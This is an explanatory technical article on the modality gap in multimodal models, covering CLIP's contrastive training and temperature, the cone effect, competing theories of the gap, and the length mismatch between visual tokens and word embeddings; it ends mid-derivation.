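# The modality gap: aligning language with images, sensor streams and numerical series in multimodal models

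## How language models take in images, sound and numerical series

A large language model is a neural network that learns from a large amount of text to predict which piece of text comes next. It computes with vectors (lists of numbers), and a table supplies one vector for each piece of text. This makes other kinds of input easy to add. If a program can convert a photograph, a speech recording or a heart trace into vectors of the right size, those vectors can go in the same sequence as the text vectors. Each kind of input is called a modality, and models that accept several are called multimodal.

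Researchers use the term "modality gap" for several shortcomings of this arrangement. It can mean a distance between the vectors for pictures and those for sentences, signals that enter a language model as vectors unlike any it received in training, or lower accuracy when a question is given as an image instead of text. Most of the evidence comes from open models, because commercial developers publish little about their architectures.

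### Tokens and word embeddings

A tokeniser first cuts the text into tokens, which are words, parts of words, digits and punctuation marks from a fixed list called the vocabulary. The tokeniser of Gemma 4, a family of open models, has a vocabulary of 262,000 entries and splits numbers into single digits, according to Google DeepMind's *Gemma 4 Technical Report* (2026). The number 2026 therefore takes up four tokens.

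The model stores one vector for each vocabulary entry as a row in a table called the embedding matrix. To look up a token, the model copies its row, which is called the token's word embedding even when the token is only a fragment of a word. Each row has 3,584 numbers in the open model Qwen2.5-7B. The model learns these numbers during training, and tokens with similar uses tend to end up with similar rows.

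### Measures for comparing vectors

A vector of two numbers can be drawn as an arrow on paper, and the usual measures work the same way for vectors of thousands of numbers. The norm is the arrow's length, so the norm of (3, 4) is √(3² + 4²) = 5. Cosine similarity compares the directions of two vectors and ignores their lengths. It is the dot product (the sum of the products of matching coordinates) divided by the product of the two norms. For (3, 4) and (4, 3), it is 24/25, or 0.96. It is 1 for vectors that point the same way, such as (3, 4) and (30, 40), 0 for vectors at a right angle, such as (3, 4) and (4, −3), and −1 for vectors that point in opposite directions.

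Other measures describe a whole cloud of vectors. For example, the points (1, 1), (5, 5), (2, 4) and (4, 2) have a mean of (3, 3). Their covariance measures how much each coordinate varies around its mean and whether the two vary together. Each coordinate has a variance (average squared deviation) of 2.5, and the average product of the two deviations is 1.5, which is positive because large first coordinates tend to go with large second ones. The principal components are the perpendicular directions that account for the most spread, in order. The first runs along the rising diagonal with a variance of 4 and the second runs across it with a variance of 1, so the first accounts for 80% of the spread.

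Two clouds of points can have the same mean but little else in common. The points (3, 1), (3, 5), (1, 3) and (5, 3) also average to (3, 3), but their coordinates are uncorrelated and their variance is the same in every direction.

### What happens inside the network

Nearly all current language models are transformers, which are stacks of layers with the same design. Each token has a running vector that starts as its word embedding, and every layer adds an update to it. The path along which these running vectors travel is known as the residual stream. Li, Xue and colleagues (2025), in *The Unseen Bias*, write one step of the widespread "pre-norm" design as

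$$h^{(l+1)} = h^{(l)} + F(\mathrm{Norm}(h^{(l)}))$$

where *h* is the running vector, *l* counts the steps and *F* is the block that computes the update. A layer takes two such steps. In one, *F* is attention, which moves information between positions in the sequence. In the other it is a feed-forward network, which transforms each position on its own.

Attention multiplies each normalised vector by three learned matrices to get a query, a key and a value. The dot product of one position's query with another position's key gives a score. A function called softmax turns the scores into positive weights that sum to 1 (scores of 2 and 0 become weights of 0.88 and 0.12), and the output is the weighted sum of the values:

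$$\mathrm{softmax}\left(\frac{QK^\top}{\sqrt{d_k}}\right)V$$

Here *Q*, *K* and *V* contain the queries, keys and values of all positions, and *d<sub>k</sub>* is the number of components in each key. In a model that generates text, each word position draws only on itself and on earlier positions. A layer runs many attention heads in parallel, and its attention output is the sum of one contribution per head (Caffagni, Compagnoni and colleagues, 2026, *Mind the Heads*). Attention lets the word "colour" in a question pick up information from a picture placed before it. After the last layer, the model converts the final running vector into a probability for every entry in the vocabulary.

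The normalisation in the formula is usually RMS normalisation (RMS stands for root mean square):

$$\mathrm{RMSNorm}(x) = \frac{x}{\sqrt{\frac{1}{D}\lVert x\rVert_2^2 + \epsilon}} \odot g$$

RMSNorm divides a vector of *D* coordinates by the square root of their mean square, with a tiny constant ε added to prevent division by zero, and then multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor in *g*. With all factors set to 1, the vectors (3, 4) and (30, 40) both become roughly (0.85, 1.13), so the next block receives the same input and computes the same update in both cases.

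A vector's length still affects how far an update turns it, because the model adds the update to the original vector, not the normalised one. For example, adding the update (4, −3) to (3, 4) gives (7, 1), a turn of 45 degrees. The same update turns (30, 40), which has the same direction but is ten times as long, by less than 6 degrees, to (34, 37).

### From raw data to one input sequence

A language model needs two extra components to take in an image: an encoder, a network that turns raw data into vectors, and a connector, often called a projector, which maps those vectors to the width of the model's word embeddings. *Dynamic Token Merging for Efficient Vision-Language Models* (2026) describes this process for Gemma 3, the predecessor of Gemma 4. The encoder divides an image of 896 by 896 pixels into a 64 by 64 grid of squares, each 14 by 14 pixels, and produces a vector for each of the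 4,096 squares. Averaging over neighbouring squares reduces the grid to 16 by 16, and a single matrix multiplication then maps the remaining 256 vectors to the language model's width. Each resulting vector is a visual token, which takes up one position in the sequence, as a word would, but has no entry in the vocabulary.

Heart traces are handled in much the same way. *ECG-LLM* (Selivanov, Jungmann and colleagues, 2026) describes a model that answers questions about electrocardiograms, which record the heart's electrical activity through 12 channels, or leads. The model takes in five seconds of recording at 500 readings per second, or 2,500 readings per lead. Its encoder cuts each lead into 25 patches of 100 readings, each covering a fifth of a second, and turns each of the 300 patches into a vector of 768 numbers. The researchers trained the encoder on heart traces alone, by hiding three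 quarters of the patches and having it reconstruct them. The connector, a small two-layer network, processes each vector separately and passes all 300 to Llama-3.1-8B, an open language model. They are placed after the words "Here is the ECG:" and before the clinician's question.

Models take in sound the same way, but split it into short chunks of time. The smaller Gemma 4 models run speech through an encoder in chunks of 40 milliseconds. The 12-billion-parameter version has no separate encoders, so it projects the 640 numbers in each chunk (40 milliseconds at 16,000 readings per second) directly into the embedding space. It handles image patches of 48 by 48 pixels similarly, using one large matrix multiplication and adding information about position.

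The result in each case is a joint input sequence. Krojer, Nayak and colleagues (2026), in *LatentLens*, write it as

$$[p_1, \ldots, p_{T_v}, e_1, \ldots, e_{T_t}]$$

with projected image vectors *p* and word embeddings *e*. A Gemma 3 prompt with one picture and a 20-token question thus has 276 positions, leaving aside any formatting tokens. The order is flexible. *OpenTSLM* (2025), a family of models for medical signals, has a variant that alternates the vectors of several series with written descriptions of each. From the first layer onwards the same weights process every position, whatever its origin.

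Developers can also feed numerical data to a language model without a dedicated signal connector. They can write the readings as digits, plot them for a model that accepts images, or convert them into discrete codes added to the model's vocabulary, as *HeartLLM* (2025) does for heart traces.

### Why the added vectors may cause trouble

While a language model trains on text, its first layer receives only rows of the embedding table. For Gemma 4's vocabulary, these are at most 262,000 isolated points in a space with thousands of dimensions. A connector's output, by contrast, varies continuously with the image or signal and can land anywhere its weights allow, including regions with no word embeddings.

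Training does little to prevent this directly. Yoon, Jung and colleagues (2025), in *Visual Representation Alignment for Multimodal Large Language Models*, point out that the usual training objective scores only the text the model produces, so visual tokens are supervised indirectly. Training therefore adjusts the connector to produce vectors that help predict the right words, whether or not those vectors resemble word embeddings. Selivanov and colleagues planned for this in their heart model by training only the connector for the first 1,500 steps. They wanted to bring its output into roughly the right region before adapting the language model, which might otherwise have had to compensate for "poorly scaled ECG tokens".

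This gives reason to expect trouble but doesn't prove it. Even with pure text, deeper layers process a much greater variety of vectors, because attention mixes each token with its context. Language models also tolerate unfamiliar input rather well. Krojer and colleagues trained only the connectors between three image encoders and three language models. An automatic judge gave the image captions from the nine combinations an average score of 6.0 out of 10, compared with 8.5 for Qwen2-VL-7B, a finished vision-language model.

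### Three meanings of "modality gap"

A **geometric gap** is a separation between the regions that the embeddings of two modalities occupy in a shared space. The standard example is CLIP, a dual encoder with one encoder for images and one for captions. Training pulls matching pairs together, but the image embeddings still lie in a different region from the caption embeddings. As a simplified example in three dimensions, let a dog photo be (1, 0, 1), a cat photo (0, 1, 1), the dog caption (1, 0, −1) and the cat caption (0, 1, −1). Only the third coordinate separates photos from captions, yet the two photos have a cosine similarity of 0.5, while the dog photo and its own caption have a similarity of 0.

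**Input mismatch** is a difference in length, direction or spread between the non-text vectors that enter a language model and its word embeddings. Li and colleagues measured it in LLaVA-1.5, an open vision-language model widely used in research. Visual tokens leaving the connector had an average norm, or length, of 39.96, about 37 times the average of 1.08 for word embeddings.

A **performance gap** is a drop in accuracy when the same model gets the same content in another modality instead of text. Its size and even its direction depend on the task. *OpenTSLM* includes a test in which GPT-4o, a commercial model from 2024, had to name the sleep stage in 30-second recordings of brain activity. Its macro-F1 score, which runs from 0 to 100 and weights all classes equally, was 15.47 with the readings typed out as digits and 4.82 with the same readings as a plot. Both scores are poor. On recognising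 physical activities from motion sensors, the model did better with plots, scoring 10.83 compared with 2.95 for digits.

None of the three logically implies another. In the toy example, the geometric gap does not harm matching, because the dog photo is still closer to the dog caption (0) than to the cat caption (−0.5). A gap inside CLIP also does not determine what a language model receives. Systems like LLaVA keep CLIP's image encoder but drop its text encoder, and the connector then moves the image vectors elsewhere. Some image encoders were never trained with text. DINOv2, one of the three that Krojer and colleagues used, learned from images alone, so it has no shared space with text in which to measure a gap. Its combinations still produced captions, though weaker ones (4.4 on average, against 6.8 for the encoders trained on image-text pairs).

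A model can also perform poorly when its input matches its word embeddings. If a connector mapped every image patch to the exact embedding of the word "the", the vectors would have the right length and be ones the model already uses, but they would carry no information about the picture. Typed digits also come straight from the embedding table, yet GPT-4o did worse with them than with plots on the activity task. A vector can also be unlike the word embeddings and still be meaningful. Krojer and colleagues used cosine similarity to find the word embeddings nearest to each visual token, then had GPT-5 judge whether any of the top five fitted that part of the image. Across 15 models, 32% of the tokens passed. The share was 68% when the same tokens were compared with the running vectors of words inside full sentences.

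That leaves open whether one gap causes another in practice. Li and colleagues argue that excess vector length reduces accuracy because long vectors change direction slowly, but experiments have to settle this.

Work on time series often uses the term even more loosely. *OpenTSLM* uses "modality gap" to mean the contrast between continuous signals and discrete text. In the survey *Towards Cross-Modality Modeling for Time Series Analytics*, Liu, Zhou and colleagues write of a "cross-modality gap" because language models learn from text and were not designed for time series. Both phrases describe a difference between kinds of data rather than a measurable distance between vectors or a measurable loss of accuracy.

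## Why contrastively trained models keep images and text apart

The best-known modality gap is the geometric one in CLIP, which OpenAI trained on 400 million pairs of images and captions. Its image and text encoders produce embeddings with the same number of dimensions, and the model scales each embedding to length 1. Researchers have disagreed since 2022 about why the image and caption embeddings stay apart and whether it matters.

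### The contrastive loss and its temperature

CLIP learns from batches of *N* pairs. Each image in a batch has one right caption and *N* − 1 wrong ones, and the contrastive loss (the quantity that training reduces) measures how badly the model picks out the right one. Liang, Zhang and colleagues (2022), in *Mind the Gap*, define an image-to-text half of it that is equivalent to

$$\mathcal{L}_{I\to T} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log\Bigl(1+\sum_{j\neq i} e^{(s_{ij}-s_{ii})/\tau}\Bigr)$$

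where *s<sub>ij</sub>* is the dot product of *x<sub>i</sub>*, the embedding of the *i*-th image, and *y<sub>j</sub>*, the embedding of the *j*-th caption. The logarithm for each image equals −log *p*, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the right caption. The other half starts from a caption and looks for its image, and the full loss is the average of the two. Because every embedding has length 1, each dot product is a cosine similarity.

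The temperature *τ* sets how strongly differences in similarity affect the loss. Suppose an image has a similarity of 0.30 to its own caption and 0.25 to the only other caption in the batch. The right caption then gets a probability of 0.51 at *τ* = 1 and 0.993 at *τ* = 1/100. If the two similarities are swapped, the loss for this image is 0.72 at *τ* = 1 but 5.01 at *τ* = 1/100, so a low temperature penalizes mistakes much more heavily. CLIP learns its temperature along with its other parameters, starting at 0.07 and ending at 0.01.

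The contrastive loss allows a gap between images and text. It depends only on differences between similarities, so lowering every image-caption similarity by the same amount doesn't change the loss. It also compares images only with captions, not with other images, so it doesn't directly penalize a model for placing all its images close together.

Liang and colleagues define the gap as the difference between the mean image embedding and the mean text embedding:

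$$\vec{\Delta}_{\mathrm{gap}} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}x_i - \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}y_i$$

The length of this vector can range from 0 to 2. For CLIP it was 0.82, measured on 5,000 image-caption pairs from MSCOCO, a standard collection of captioned photographs. The team found similar gaps in models that pair text with videos, medical images and amino-acid sequences. Later researchers have also measured the gap by the angle between the two means, or by training a linear classifier to tell image embeddings from text embeddings. The classifier's accuracy is about 50% if the two sets are thoroughly mixed and 100% if a flat boundary separates them.

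### The cone effect

Liang and colleagues' explanation starts with conditions that exist before training. For each of three trained encoders, they computed the cosine similarity between all pairs of 5,000 embeddings. The averages were 0.56 for ResNet-18, an image network, 0.47 for CLIP's image encoder and 0.51 for its text encoder. Vectors spread evenly over all directions would average about 0, so these embeddings are crowded into a narrow range of directions, a pattern known as the cone effect.

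Earlier work on language models had blamed the effect on the uneven frequencies of words. But Liang and colleagues also found it in networks with random weights, where it was even stronger (an average of 0.99 in an untrained ResNet), and with random noise as input. They proved a theorem that helps to explain this. It concerns a layer that multiplies its input by a random matrix *W*, adds a random vector *b*, and applies ReLU, a function that replaces negative numbers with zero. The entries of *W* and *b* come from a normal distribution with mean 0 and variance 1/*d*<sub>out</sub>, where *d*<sub>out</sub> is the number of outputs. Let *u* and *v* be two inputs, with *u* being *r* times as long as *v*. If

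$$\cos(u,v) < \left(\tfrac{1}{2}\left(r+\tfrac{1}{r}\right)\right)^{-1}$$

then the two outputs have a higher cosine similarity than the two inputs, with a probability of at least 1 − *O*(1/*d*<sub>out</sub>). In other words, exceptions become rare as the layer gets wider. For inputs of equal length the bound is 1, so the theorem covers any two that don't point in exactly the same direction. If one is twice as long as the other, the bound is 0.8.

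ReLU's contribution is easy to see in two dimensions. The vectors (1, −1) and (−1, 1) point in opposite directions, with a cosine similarity of −1. ReLU turns them into (1, 0) and (0, 1), which have a similarity of 0. A deep network applies ReLU many times, and the angles keep shrinking.

Each random draw of weights also produces its own cone. Initialising one architecture 25 times and feeding it the same data produced 25 distinct cones. CLIP's two encoders start from separate random weights, so their embeddings are apart before training begins, and would be even if both encoders processed images. However, the theorem applies to random layers, and training moves embeddings a long way, so the cone effect alone doesn't explain why the gap remains after training.

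### Initialisation against optimisation

To see how the loss responds to the gap, Liang and colleagues shifted all of CLIP's image and text embeddings towards each other along the line between the two means. They then rescaled every vector to length 1 and recomputed the loss. At a temperature of 1/100, the loss was lowest at CLIP's original gap of 0.82, and closing the gap increased it. At higher temperatures this increase faded, and a smaller gap gave a lower loss. They also trained CLIP further at six fixed temperatures between 1/100 and 1, and found that higher temperatures led to smaller final gaps.

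The shift experiment is weaker evidence than it looks. Training had already tuned CLIP's embeddings to this loss at this temperature, so almost any crude shift of all the embeddings would probably make the loss worse, even if a better arrangement exists.

In a second, more informative test, Liang and colleagues trained two CLIP models from scratch on MSCOCO at a fixed temperature of 1/100. The first started from ordinary random weights, and its gap grew from 1.19 to 1.30 during training. For the second, they used a matrix to rotate the text embeddings onto the image embeddings before training, which cut the initial gap to 0.04. During training, the gap grew back to 0.75.

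Training opens a gap by itself, at least at this temperature, since the second model's gap started near 0.04 and grew. The starting point still matters, because the second model's final gap was 57% of the first one's, though longer training might have brought the two closer. The models learned from a small dataset in batches of 64, so the percentage may not hold for CLIP.

### The loss as the cause

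Fahim, Murphy and Fyshe (2024), in *It's Not a Modality Gap*, argue that the contrastive loss creates the gap whenever there are two encoders, whatever the data. They tried to remove every other suspected cause. They replaced CLIP's text encoder with a second image encoder, so there was only one modality. They shifted the second encoder's embeddings onto the first's, so training began without a gap. They paired each image with itself, so no pair was mismatched. After 1,200 passes through 2,048 images, the loss had fallen from 4.83 to 0.00. A linear classifier could then separate the two encoders' outputs with 100% accuracy, up from 50% before training.

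The distance between the means, however, had grown only from 0.00 to 0.06, compared with 0.82 in CLIP. The experiment shows that training can separate two sets of embeddings of the same modality, but it doesn't reproduce a gap as large as CLIP's.

Fahim and colleagues think the underlying problem is that the embeddings occupy too little of the available space. When they gave CLIP embeddings of only three dimensions, the two modalities merged and spread over the sphere. When they fine-tuned CLIP (trained it further) with larger embeddings, the distance between their means rose from 0.10 at 32 dimensions to 0.31 at 64 and 0.66 at 128.

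### Temperature and mismatched pairs

Yaras, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Explaining and Mitigating the Modality Gap in Contrastive Multimodal Learning*, offer a mechanism. In their model, every image embedding has one extra coordinate with the value *γ*, and every text embedding has −*γ* in the same place. The other coordinates shrink to keep the length at 1. The distance between the means is then at least 2*γ*, and the similarity between an image and a caption becomes

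$$(1-\gamma^2)\,x\cdot y-\gamma^2$$

where *x* and *y* are the embeddings without the extra coordinate. The final −*γ*² is the same for every pair, so it has no effect on the loss. What remains is the factor 1 − *γ*², which shrinks all differences between similarities. Dividing by a low temperature magnifies them. A wider gap therefore affects the loss in the same way as a higher temperature.

This can lower the loss when a model makes mistakes. For example, a model might choose between one right and one wrong caption for each of ten images, at a temperature of 1/100. For nine images, the right caption's similarity to the image is 0.05 higher than the wrong caption's, and for the tenth it is 0.05 lower. The average loss is 0.51. A gap with *γ*² = 0.5 halves all these differences and reduces the average loss to 0.33, though the model still gets the tenth image wrong.

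Yaras and colleagues call an image-text pair mismatched if either member is closer to some other embedding than to its partner. With random weights most pairs are mismatched, so their theory predicts that the gap will grow at first. The gap grew in all 100 random initialisations of CLIP they tried, by an average of about 0.15 in the first ten training steps.

Once most pairs match, larger differences lower the loss. The model can get them by closing the gap or by lowering the temperature, and lowering the temperature is much faster. CLIP learns the inverse temperature *β* = 1/*τ* as an exponential, and in that case the two quantities change together according to

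$$\frac{d\gamma}{d\beta} = -\frac{2\gamma}{\beta(1-\gamma^2)}$$

With *γ* = 0.4 and *β* = 100, for example, *γ* falls by only about 0.01 while *β* rises by 1. If all pairs stay matched by some minimum margin, the gap can shrink no faster than 1/(log *t*)², where *t* is training time. Extending training from *t* = 10,000 to *t* = 100 million would lower that limit only to a quarter of its earlier value. In a 10,000-step run on 2,048 MSCOCO pairs, the gap closely followed the 1/(log *t*)² curve.

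### Unequal information in images and captions

Schrodi, Hoffmann and colleagues (2024), in *Two Effects, One Trigger*, put the main cause in the data. Their argument has four steps:

1. An image contains far more than its caption mentions.
2. The image encoder can't know which details the caption will mention, so it can't match the caption's embedding exactly.
3. With the similarity of matching pairs limited in this way, the model can reduce the loss further only by making non-matching pairs less similar.
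4. The loss compares images only with captions, so this pushes the two modalities apart.

The team tested the argument on pictures of handwritten digits that varied in features such as colour, size and thickness. Every caption named the digit, and the researchers varied how many of the other features it included. The gap shrank as the captions included more features. When they included every feature, training closed the gap even if it was large at the start, which contradicts the idea that the cone effect is the main cause. The pattern also held for real photographs, where CLIP models trained on 12 million web images had a larger gap when the researchers deleted half or three quarters of each caption.

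Steps 1 and 2 are hard to dispute. The last step is weaker, because non-matching pairs can become less similar without the two modalities moving apart as groups. Yaras and colleagues' mechanism can explain why the groups would separate. Captions that omit details make some pairs impossible to match reliably, and a gap reduces how much the resulting mistakes add to the loss. Another of Schrodi and colleagues' experiments is consistent with this explanation. They took a model trained on full captions and continued training it on captions cut to a quarter of their length. The gap widened more when they froze the temperature than when the model could still adjust it.

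### Which claims conflict

Fahim and colleagues found a gap between the embeddings of two encoders that saw identical images, while Schrodi and colleagues found that the gap closes when both sides carry the same information. These findings conflict less than they seem to, since the final distance in Fahim and colleagues' experiment was only 0.06. Their experiment also doesn't rule out mismatched pairs as a cause of the gap. Every pair in the data was correct, but the encoders started with different random weights, so their embeddings of the same image didn't match at first. The initial loss was 4.83, higher than the 4.16 a model would get by giving all 64 images in a batch equal probability.

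Mager, Nassar and Hansen (2026), in *On the modality gap and the contrastive loss in multi-modal representation learning*, gave two image encoders identical initial weights and trained them on handwritten digits. Each encoder received its own randomly rotated, cropped and noisy copy of the same digit. At a temperature of 0.01, the two sets of embeddings separated right after training began, and the final distance between their means was 0.75. At a temperature of 0.09, the distance was 0.07, and a linear classifier could barely tell the two encoders' embeddings apart.

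A large gap therefore doesn't require two modalities or different starting weights. It doesn't require one side to have more information either, because both encoders got equally distorted copies, though unequal information remains a likely cause for photographs and captions. The result also narrows Fahim and colleagues' claim, since the loss produces a large gap only at low temperatures. Mager and colleagues' explanation is close to that of Yaras and colleagues. At very low temperatures, when a wrong caption ranks first for an image, the loss is roughly that caption's lead in similarity over the correct one, divided by *τ*. A model that can't correct the ranking can still reduce this loss by making all similarities more alike.

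*Decipher the Modality Gap in Multimodal Contrastive Learning* (Yi, Douady and Chen, 2025), a theoretical paper, seems to contradict all of this. It proves that the contrastive loss is lowest when every image embedding coincides with its caption's and the pairs spread evenly over the sphere, which leaves no gap. The optimal gap is still zero, at any temperature, when each modality has to stay within a cone. Yi, Douady and Chen conclude that neither the cone effect nor temperature causes the gap. In their account, a gap remains only if the image and text embeddings collapse into different subspaces, meaning that each set leaves some dimensions unused. The gap then shrinks to the smallest possible angle between the two subspaces. CLIP's embeddings do show such a collapse.

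These proofs describe the minimum of the loss with unlimited data in a single batch, while the experiments describe where training ends, which can be far from that minimum. At a temperature of 1/100 with batches of 64, a model that scores every correct match 0.2 above the mismatches has a loss of about 0.0000001, with or without a gap. Further training then barely moves it towards the ideal arrangement. The proof about cones also follows a matching pair at the centres of the two cones, which leaves out the mismatched pairs that the other accounts depend on. The theorem refutes the claim that a gap is part of the best solution to the contrastive loss, but it doesn't refute the weaker finding that temperature matters during training.

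Yi and colleagues don't explain why the embeddings collapse, but they suspect that unequal information contributes. The experiments most clearly link the gap to a low temperature combined with pairs that the model can't match reliably. Sparse captions can make matching unreliable, and so can random initial weights.

### Whether closing the gap helps

Liang and colleagues tested whether a smaller gap is better by shifting CLIP's embeddings by various amounts and measuring its accuracy at zero-shot classification. In this task, the model compares an image with a short caption naming each class and picks the class whose caption has the most similar embedding. On EuroSAT, a set of satellite images, a smaller gap raised accuracy from 54.1% to 56.5%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, a larger gap raised it from 90.1% to 90.8%. Accuracy on the other three datasets changed by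 less than one percentage point. These figures come from the best shift for each dataset, and picking the best of many settings usually produces a small gain by chance.

Comparing existing models doesn't settle whether a smaller gap improves performance either. Schrodi and colleagues compared 98 models and found that those with larger gaps tended to perform slightly better. Bigger models and bigger training sets explain this, and after the team controlled for such factors, smaller gaps went with better performance.

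Experiments that reduce the gap during training have had mixed results. Yaras and colleagues trained CLIP models from scratch on MSCOCO using several methods of reducing the gap, such as fixing the temperature at values up to 0.1. Models with smaller gaps were better at retrieval (finding the caption for an image or the image for a caption). Zero-shot accuracy was not clearly related to the gap and depended more on how evenly the embeddings were spread.

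Mager and colleagues fine-tuned the original CLIP on MSCOCO and compared several ways of closing the gap. One was to raise the temperature to 0.70, and another was to add loss terms from Fahim and colleagues that pull matching pairs together and spread the embeddings out. Mager and colleagues' own method, xNCE, swaps the embeddings of some images and captions within each batch. The loss then also contrasts images with other images, so moving all captions away from all images no longer helps reduce it.

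| Training method | Distance between means | Right caption ranked first | Zero-shot accuracy on ImageNet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Standard loss | 0.88 | 75.8% | 51.9% |
| Standard loss, temperature raised to 0.70 | 0.02 | 49.7% | 15.5% |
| Standard loss with added terms | 0.12 | 76.3% | 43.6% |
| xNCE, 1% swapped | 0.12 | 75.8% | 54.0% |
| xNCE, 50% swapped | 0.05 | 75.2% | 46.3% |

The smallest gap came with by far the worst accuracy, and two models with the same gap of 0.12 differed by more than ten percentage points on ImageNet. The size of the gap is therefore a poor guide to quality. The high-temperature result doesn't contradict Yaras and colleagues, because the temperature of 0.70 is seven times as high as 0.1 and training started from a fully trained model. The result for the added terms is harder to reconcile with Fahim and colleagues, who reported that these terms improved zero-shot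 accuracy. But their models had much smaller embeddings and scored only about 13% to 15% on ImageNet.

Shifting a model's embeddings after training usually harms its performance. Yi and colleagues moved CLIP's image embeddings towards its text embeddings until the angle between their means had dropped from 75 to 7 degrees on CIFAR-10, and accuracy fell from 89.0% to 81.0%. On CIFAR-100, it fell from 65.2% to 54.5%. Gupta, Kansal and colleagues (2026), in *Canonicalizing Multimodal Contrastive Representation Learning*, also report a marked loss of accuracy on CIFAR-100 after such a shift. Yet they found that separately trained models largely agree on how similar a given image and caption are compared with other pairs, so the gap evidently leaves most of what the models learn about matching intact.

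### Why a constant shift can leave the rankings wrong

A small example shows what a shift can't fix. Suppose four photos and their four captions are embedded so that the first two coordinates describe the content and the third separates photos from captions.

| Subject | Photo | Caption |
|---|---|---|
| Dog | (1, 0, 1) | (1, 0, −1) |
| Cat | (0, 1, 1) | (0, −1, −1) |
| Car | (−1, 0, 1) | (−1, 0, −1) |
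| Boat | (0, −1, 1) | (0, 1, −1) |

The mean photo is (0, 0, 1) and the mean caption is (0, 0, −1). The cat photo has a cosine similarity of −1 to its own caption and 0 to the boat caption, so the model picks "boat". It also picks "cat" for the boat photo, but gets the other two photos right.

Subtracting (0, 0, 1) from every photo and adding it to every caption moves both means to (0, 0, 0), which removes the gap. The two sets also have the same spread. But the cat photo is now (0, 1, 0), the cat caption (0, −1, 0) and the boat caption (0, 1, 0). The photo's similarity is now −1 to the cat caption and 1 to the boat caption, so the model still picks "boat". It gets the same two answers out of four right as it did before the shift.

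CLIP has a milder form of this problem. Schrodi and colleagues checked whether classes with similar image embeddings also have similar text embeddings. They compared how the two sets of embeddings order classes by closeness, using a disagreement score that is 0 for identical orderings and averages 0.5 for unrelated ones. The score was about 0.5 in most of their tests. A constant shift moves each set as a block, so it can't make such orderings agree.

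A shift can also make correct answers wrong. Suppose three dog photos score 0.05, 0.25 and 0.25 higher with the caption "dog" than with "cat", and a cat photo scores 0.05 higher with "cat". All four are classified correctly, and on average the photos score 0.125 higher with "dog". Shifting all the photo embeddings so that their mean lands on the midpoint of the two caption embeddings subtracts this average from each photo's "dog" minus "cat" difference. The first dog photo now scores 0.075 higher with "cat" and is misclassified. Rescaling the photo embeddings to length 1 afterwards doesn't change which caption scores higher.

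### Information found in only one modality

Yi and colleagues tried a more selective correction than a uniform shift, projecting CLIP's embeddings onto the dimensions that images and text share. This closed the gap about as far as a shift did but lowered accuracy less. On CIFAR-10, accuracy fell from 89.0% to 86.4% with the projection, compared with 81.0% with the shift.

In *Cross-Modal Redundancy and the Geometry of Vision–Language Embeddings*, Dhimoïla, Fel and colleagues (2026) examined what the gap consists of. They used a sparse autoencoder, a network that rewrites each embedding as a sum of a few entries from a large learned dictionary of directions. They added a training term that favored using the same entries, with similar strength, for matching images and captions. They applied this method to one million embeddings for each of six models, including two versions of CLIP.

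Most dictionary entries were moderately active for both images and text. A few very strong ones were active for only one modality and acted almost like a constant label for "image" or "text". Others picked up details such as badly cropped pictures or patterns in written names. Deleting all single-modality entries made the image and text embeddings mix. Shifting the embeddings by a constant only aligned their means and left the two distributions clearly apart.

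Retrieval suffered little in five of the six models, where the team's measure of lost recall was at most 0.021, but the smaller CLIP model had a more serious loss of 0.125. The comparison also uses embeddings rebuilt from the dictionary, which capture 74% to 89% of the original variance. Within these limits, the work explains why some corrections do less damage than others. If the single-modality directions are at right angles to each other and to the shared ones, they add nothing to the dot product of an image and a caption, so removing them can't change a ranking based on it. However, the study describes the gap in finished models and doesn't show which part of training produced it.

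### Text as a substitute for images

Correcting the gap can be useful even if it doesn't improve retrieval. In *Modality Gap-Driven Subspace Alignment Training Paradigm For Multimodal Large Language Models*, Yu, Xin and colleagues (2026) correct the gap to train vision-language models with fewer images. They describe it as a stable offset plus a remainder that varies more in some directions than in others, so a constant shift wouldn't fully correct it. Their method, ReAlign, moves text embeddings into the region of the image embeddings in three steps, called Anchor, Trace and Centroid Alignment. ReAlign needs no training and uses only statistics from large collections of images and texts, which don't have to be paired.

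A second method, ReVision, uses the converted text embeddings as stand-ins for images in an early stage of training. The model learns from text alone what image embeddings look like, and is then trained to follow instructions about real images. Yu and colleagues conclude that unpaired text can effectively replace expensive image-text pairs at this early stage.

The idea is plausible because a converted embedding keeps the meaning of a known sentence, so the model has something definite to learn. But the embedding can't contain visual details that the sentence leaves out, so the model has to learn these from real images later. Matching the statistics of two sets also doesn't guarantee that their meanings match, as the cat and boat photos show. Researchers who work with time series call this problem pseudo-alignment.

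## Why non-text vectors can mismatch the word vectors beside them

Closing the gap inside CLIP would not guarantee that a language model receives image vectors resembling its word embeddings. CLIP's contrastive loss compares one pooled vector per image with one vector per caption. LLaVA-1.5 instead takes 576 feature vectors from CLIP's image encoder, one per image patch, and the loss never compares these with captions directly.

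The geometric gap and input mismatch can change independently. Multiplying a connector's output by ten makes every visual token's vector ten times as long but leaves the gap inside CLIP unchanged. Differences in length can't arise in CLIP's shared space because every embedding there has length 1. The two problems may still share a cause, since both start from the same encoder.

Visual tokens can differ from word embeddings in length, direction, number and how much meaning each one carries. Most measurements come from images, but the reasoning applies to any signal that enters a language model as vectors.

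### Length

Li and colleagues measured average vector lengths in four open models, using 1,000 samples from image benchmarks.

| Model | Encoder output | Visual tokens after the connector | Word embeddings | Visual tokens relative to words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLaVA-1.5 | 28.71 | 39.96 | 1.08 | 37 times |
| Qwen2.5-VL | 3,484.24 | 56.88 | 0.86 | 66 times |
| Kimi-VL | 137.93 | 4.78 | 0.85 | 5.6 times |
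| GLM-4.1V | 47.44 | 4.58 | 0.80 | 5.7 times |

One explanation for the difference in length between image and word vectors is that image encoders are usually pre-norm transformers. Each layer adds an update to the running vector and nothing shortens the sum, so a deep encoder tends to produce long vectors. Word embeddings come straight from a table, without this accumulation. All the connectors except LLaVA-1.5's contain normalisation layers, yet Qwen2.5-VL's visual token vectors are still 12 times as long as GLM-4.1V's.

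Visual token lengths vary widely around these averages. In LLaVA-1.5 their standard deviation is 45.58, which is more than the mean. Lengths can't be negative, so a minority of very long tokens must be pulling the average up. *Beyond Semantics* (Qi, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports visual tokens with lengths from about 10 to 1,000 in the same model, compared with 0.3 to 1 for text tokens.

Length matters because the same update turns a long vector less than a short one. Suppose a block adds an update of length *C* to a running vector *h*, at an angle *φ* to it. The part of the update that runs along *h* changes only its length, and the part at a right angle turns it. The vector turns by an angle *θ*, where

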